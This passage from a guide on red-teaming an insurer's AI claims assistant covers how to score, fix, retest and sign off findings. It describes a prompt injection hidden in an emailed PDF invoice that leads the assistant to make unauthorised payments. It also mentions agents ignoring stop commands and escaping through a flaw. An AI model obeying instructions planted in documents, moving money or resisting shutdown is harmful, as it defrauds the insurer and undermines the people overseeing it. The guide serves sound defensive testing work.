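| Estimating fraud losses | No, because the score doesn't show how many people will try or what each success costs |
| Raising the €500 payment limit or ending human review | No |

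When a vendor quotes a score, the consulting firm should ask who ran the test, which safeguards were on, how many attempts each attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence. If the vendor can't say whether the attacker could adapt, the firm should assume that the attacks were fixed. It can then use a day of the testing budget to run an adaptive search for attacks on the assistant. The insurer will learn more from that search than from a second benchmark score.

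## How are findings rated, fixed and signed off?

A finding is a weakness that a tester has demonstrated in a particular system. The tester rates it and recommends a fix, the builder or integrator makes the fix, and the tester repeats the attack. Someone at the client then decides whether to accept the risk that remains.

In one finding from the test of the claims assistant, the tester emailed a PDF garage invoice containing a hidden instruction. When a claims handler asked for a summary of the claim, the assistant paid €480 to an account not listed in the claim in 3 of 100 runs.

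### Severity under CVSS

Security testers commonly rate weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, maintains it. The current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has 11 base metrics, five for how an attack works and six for the harm it does. For the payment finding, a tester might choose these values:

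| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The attack arrives by email |
| Attack Complexity | Low | No guardrail checks attachments, so the attacker has none to evade |
| Attack Requirements | None | Disputable, see below |
| Privileges Required | None | Anyone can email the inbox |
| User Interaction | Passive | A handler only has to do ordinary work on the claim |
| Impact (six metrics) | Low for integrity, otherwise none | Each payment is at most €500, and no data leaks |

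These values give a score of 5.3, which is Medium. The other bands are Low (below 4), High (from 7) and Critical (from 9).

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. FIRST states that Attack Complexity doesn't depend on the number of attempts an attacker needs. Attack Requirements comes closer, because its value is "Present" if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, so that the attack may need several attempts. The standard example is a race condition, in which an attack works only if two operations happen to run in the right order. A tester could argue that randomness in a language model's output is a similar condition, or that it isn't, because the attacker can reach the weakness every time.

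Changing that one metric to "Present" lowers the score from 5.3 to 2.3, which is rated Low. Whichever value the tester picks, an attack that works 3% of the time gets the same score as one that works 60% of the time.

The base score also leaves out the insurer's own circumstances. Clients can adjust it with environmental metrics, for example to reflect a control they have added. FIRST asks for each score to be labelled with the types of metrics used, so "CVSS-B 5.3" means a score of 5.3 from base metrics only. CVSS does not measure monetary loss.

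Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, still considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings, and thinks customer-specific ratings are needed more in AI safety. Its view of CVSS is reasonable for a missing login or a database injection, which an attacker can exploit every time, but less convincing for prompt injection, which may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

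### What OWASP's scoring project changes

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 dates from 19 March 2026, according to the summary page *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*.

The tester scores ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. For the claims assistant:

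| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Pays without a person's approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can write as well as read, within limits |
| Language | 1 | Ordinary text can trigger a tool |
| Context | 0.5 | Acts on a narrow set of claim data |
| Non-determinism | 1 | Output varies between runs, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show tool calls but not the reasons for them |
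| Persistence | 1 | The document store keeps letters between sessions |
| Identity, multi-agent, self-modification | 0 each | One fixed account, no other agents, no power to change itself |

The total is 5.5. The uplift is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, multiplied by 0.97 if a working demonstration of the attack exists:

> uplift = (10 − 5.3) × 5.5/10 × 0.97 = 2.5
>
> AIVSS = 5.3 + 2.5 = 7.8

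The same finding is therefore Medium under CVSS and High under AIVSS. If the tester had set Attack Requirements to "Present", the scores would be 2.3 (Low) and 6.4 (Medium).

AIVSS accounts for the assistant's power to make payments, which CVSS largely misses. But like CVSS, it has no input for the success rate, and it can give a more reliable attack a lower score. If the assistant obeyed the instruction every time, its non-determinism score would be 0 and the finding would score 7.4, less than it does at a success rate of 3%.

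The system also pushes findings towards the top of the scale. All ten of OWASP's worked examples come out High or Critical, compared with six under CVSS. In one, a slow prompt injection that makes an assistant give inaccurate answers rises from 2.1 to 7.1. The examples assume that the organisation has no effective safeguards, which partly explains the high scores. Still, if all of a client's findings are rated High, the ratings give little help in deciding which to fix first.

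The insurer's report should give both scores and the values behind them, alongside the success rate and the potential loss in euros. At a 3% success rate, a thief would have to send about 1,700 emails to collect 50 payments, worth €24,000 in total. A claims director can weigh that loss against the cost of a fix more easily than a score of 7.8.

### What a finding has to record

*AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a guide from the consultancy RockCyber, says that much AI red teaming consists of screenshots of a prompt that worked once, on one build, under unrecorded conditions. Testers can't repeat such a test to check whether a fix worked.

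A usable record of the payment finding could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Release of the assistant, exact version of the language model, system prompt file, guardrail configuration |
| Settings | Temperature (how much the model's output varies) and number of documents retrieved |
| Attacker's position | Can email the inbox; the tester also knew the system prompt |
| Attack | The PDF, stored separately, and the handler's question word for word |
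| Definition of success | The dummy ledger shows a payment to an account that the claim doesn't list |
| Result | 3 successes in 100 runs, each in a new conversation; 95% range 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Control | The same invoice without the instruction: no wrong payments in 100 runs |
| Consequence | Up to €500 per success, with no daily limit |
| Recommended fix | The payment software refuses accounts that the claim doesn't list |

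The report should also record the work as a whole. *Research paper* (2024), a blog post about a paper by Feffer and colleagues, lists what they recommend a team decide before red teaming starts, including who is on the team, what access and methods it has, and what counts as success. The list also covers the documents the team will produce afterwards, including an account of the resources used. If the tester tried 20 wordings and only one worked, the report should include the 19 that failed.

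Commercial reports vary in how much of this they contain. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *Pentesting of AI* promises a report that groups successful attacks by OWASP Top 10 category, each with a CVSS score, identifiers for the type of software weakness, and recommendations. This makes findings easy to sort, but the description doesn't mention success rates or the number of runs. One score per category could also hide differences in severity, since an injection that steals money and one that produces a rude reply both count as prompt injection. The company also uses CVSS version 3, and OWASP says testers should not put version 3 scores into the AIVSS formula.

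### Fixing the right layer

The builder could fix the payment finding in four places:

| Layer | Fix | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The payment software refuses accounts that the claim doesn't list | Inflate a payment to a listed account |
| Design | A model without tools copies the invoice into fixed fields, and ordinary software decides on the payment | Put false figures in the fields |
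| Guardrail | A classifier checks attachments | Reword the instruction until it gets through |
| Model | The insurer rents a more resistant model | Succeed less often |

OWASP's rule for choosing a fix is that if the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, the agent's powers are the main problem, and the client should restrict those instead of patching the flaw. The payment finding has an uplift of 2.5 on a base of 5.3, so the rule doesn't apply, but it would if Attack Requirements were set to "Present", because the uplift would then be 4.1 on a base of 2.3. The choice of fix shouldn't depend on a disputable metric. The permissions fix is the best of the four here because it works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

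The tester must check whether the assistant can also change the bank details on a claim. If it can, the fix is incomplete, because an attacker can send one email to add an account and another to collect the money.

### Working the retest

The permissions fix is easy to retest because the payment software either blocks the account or doesn't. But suppose the builder rewrites the system prompt instead, because that takes only an afternoon. The tester repeats the attack, it succeeds in 0 of 100 runs, and the builder wants to close the finding.

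The first result, 3 in 100, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At 0.6%, three or more successes in 100 runs would happen only about one time in forty, and at 8.5%, three or fewer would be equally rare. If the true rate was 0.6% all along and the new prompt changed nothing, the chance of a clean retest is:

> (1 − 0.006)^100 ≈ 55%

So a useless fix could easily pass. The two results can also be compared directly. If the new prompt had no effect, the three successes could have fallen anywhere among the 200 runs, and the chance that all three fell in the first hundred is:

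> (100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 12%

That is too high to call the difference reliable. The tester needs about 500 clean runs to rule out a remaining rate of 0.6% with 95% confidence (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). At five model calls per run and one call per second, 500 runs take about 42 minutes, so the tester has little reason to stop at 100.

More runs before the fix would help too. If the tester had seen 30 successes in 1,000 runs, the range would have been about 2.0% to 4.3%, and 149 clean runs afterwards would have been enough to show an improvement. But they would show only that the new rate is below 2%, and at 2% a thief who sends 100 emails would still get two payments on average.

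The runs also have to be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about attack success rates are based on comparisons of unlike things or measurements of low validity. A retest would compare unlike things if, for example, the first test counted all completed payments and the second counted only those the assistant mentioned in its reply.

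The system may change as well. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, warns in IEEE Spectrum about testing systems that aren't "sufficiently static". If the vendor updated the language model between the two tests, the tester may credit the new prompt with an improvement that came from the update. The tester can check this by repeating the attack against the old prompt on the same day as the new one. If the attack now fails against both, the new prompt probably wasn't the reason.

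The builder has also seen the attack and may have written the new prompt to stop that exact wording. The tester should therefore keep some wordings of the attack back for the retest and report their results separately.

### When no full fix exists

Suppose the insurer adopts the permissions fix. A dishonest garage can still send a genuine invoice for €180 with an instruction to pay €480, and the claim lists the garage's account. No rule about accounts will stop that payment. The insurer has four ways to reduce the risk:

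- **Narrower permissions.** It can lower the limit for automatic payments to €200 and cap the daily total at €2,000. More honest garages will then wait for a claims handler.
- **Human approval.** A handler can approve any payment that differs from the repair estimate. This costs less time than approving every payment, but it fails if the garage inflated the estimate too.
- **Monitoring.** An alert can go out when a garage's average payment rises by a quarter. It doesn't prevent the first thefts, and somebody has to read it.
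- **Not releasing the function.** The assistant can prepare payments for a handler to send. The insurer loses most of the time savings but keeps the summaries and the search.

The insurer can combine these measures until it can state a maximum loss. With a daily cap of €2,000 and staff who check alerts every working day, a garage that starts on Friday can take at most €6,000 before Monday.

The AIVSS score is less useful for this decision. OWASP multiplies the score by 0.67 if safeguards are strong, tested and consistently enforced, which lowers the payment finding from 7.8 to 5.2. This is the lowest multiplier allowed, and OWASP calls it provisional because it is based on contributors' judgement, not data.

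Leaks need a stricter approach than payments. The insurer can cap the money it might lose, but it can't get a claimant's medical letter back once a stranger has read it. If one attack in a hundred still makes the assistant email another claimant's documents, the insurer should release the assistant without the ability to send email.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

OWASP has the system's business owners set the acceptable level of risk, while the head of security assesses the severity and explains it to the board. It also proposes a governance board that decides which kinds of agent the company may use, and a separate committee that rates each system before release. High-risk agents need explicit approval before they go into production.

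A motor insurer with one assistant may not need two committees. The claims director, whose budget covers the losses, could sign after receiving written opinions from the head of security and the data protection officer. The project manager shouldn't sign, because a release date gives them a reason to find the risk acceptable. The consulting firm can recommend a decision but shouldn't sign either, because it doesn't bear the loss. The claims director can accept a loss of €6,000 on the insurer's behalf, but can't waive claimants' rights over their letters.

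The signed record should include the finding, the safeguards the decision relies on and the maximum loss. It should also include an expiry date, perhaps six months ahead, and a list of changes that would end the decision early, such as a higher payment limit. Without these, a decision made for a €200 limit may still apply when the limit is €2,000.

### What the firm hands over

**The test set** contains the attacks, the control letters, the scripts that read the payment ledger, and the expected results. The insurer should keep some attacks from the developers, for the same reason the tester held wordings back. The whole set needs restricted access because it contains working attacks on a live system.

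A later tester can use the test logs to check what the firm counted as a successful attack. Before sharing the logs, the firm removes personal data and adds a list of the attacks it didn't try.

**The response plan** states who may switch off the payment tool and how. OWASP lists weak emergency shutdown among the risks of agents, because an agent may ignore a stop command that passes through its own software. The insurer's switch should therefore work outside the assistant's software and cut off its access to the payment system. Before the firm leaves, a claims manager should test the switch in a drill while someone times how long payments continue afterwards.

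**The monitoring duties** state which figures staff watch, what triggers an alert, and who answers it at weekends. Each duty needs to be specific enough for someone to carry out, such as "The fraud team reviews every refused payment by noon the next working day" rather than "The insurer will monitor for anomalies".

### Can a firm judge a system it built?

A firm that tests its own assistant loses money and reputation if the assistant fails, and this can influence its judgment. In the payment finding, the tester had to choose between a score of 5.3 and one of 2.3, and between 100 clean runs and 500. An honest builder with a deadline may make the convenient choice both times and be able to justify each.

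The builder also knows things that would take an outsider days to find out, such as which check the team switched off to meet a deadline. Excluding the builder from testing would waste this knowledge. The builder can also start testing in the first week, when the design is still easy to change.

A separate team within the same firm is a partial remedy. It works better if the team reports to a partner who earns nothing from the project and if the builders can't edit its findings. The client still has only the firm's word for that separation, and both teams may miss the same flaws.

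Outside testers don't have the builder's conflict of interest, but they may have their own. A company that also sells guardrails has a reason to recommend one. If it installs the guardrail and then retests the assistant, it is judging its own work, just as the builder did. Outside testers also start with less knowledge of the system, so they can miss more in the same number of days.

In the insurer's case, the builder can run the routine checks. Before the first release, and whenever the assistant gains more power over money or data, an outside tester should choose the attacks, do the final runs and set the ratings. The insurer should hire and pay that tester itself, and require the builder to hand over its documents and answer questions. The builder can add comments to the report but not change it. If the budget doesn't cover a full outside test, an outsider can rerun the tests behind the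 builder's most important results in one day.

### How much of the testing can be automated?

The consulting firm NCC Group, which has a commercial interest because it sells human testing, made a case for human testers in July 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group says human testers still vital in AI security*, reports its consultant Steven van der Baan as saying that AI tools find weaknesses that resemble published ones, but are less reliable when a flaw depends on how one company designed its processes. In his example, an online shop let a customer apply the same discount code repeatedly while abandoning a shopping cart. Different teams had built the features involved over several years, and automated tools had found nothing significant. He adds that people are better at combining several small flaws into a serious attack, and at judging what a flaw means for a particular client.

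Van der Baan concedes that AI tools now do much of the early scanning and filter out false alarms, and he credits Google's Big Sleep with finding a previously unknown flaw in the database software SQLite. NCC Group says that 70% of security researchers use AI tools in their daily work.

The shop example shows that some tools missed one flaw. Mitchell's article doesn't name the tools or compare people and AI agents on the same systems. Van der Baan argues more broadly that a tool works from a partial picture of a system, but so does a human tester with a week to learn it. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which is also evidence against a sharp line between known and new attacks.

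Contest results don't settle the question either. The UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan (2025) ran a public challenge for about a month, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The published summary gives no result for an automated attacker on the same tasks, and the insurer can't hire a crowd of that size.

Of NCC Group's arguments, the one about business processes fits the insurer best. Someone who has worked in claims might think of opening two claims for the same accident, or of asking the assistant to correct a bank account just before a holiday weekend. An automated tool may find such routes if a person first describes the process to it. Tools are clearly better at the 500 runs of a retest, which no person should do by hand.

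A sensible plan for the insurer is to let an automated tool attack the test copy for the first two days, then give its results to human testers, who look for what it missed. The report should state whether the tool or a tester found each weakness. After two or three yearly tests, the insurer can use its own results to divide its budget between the two.
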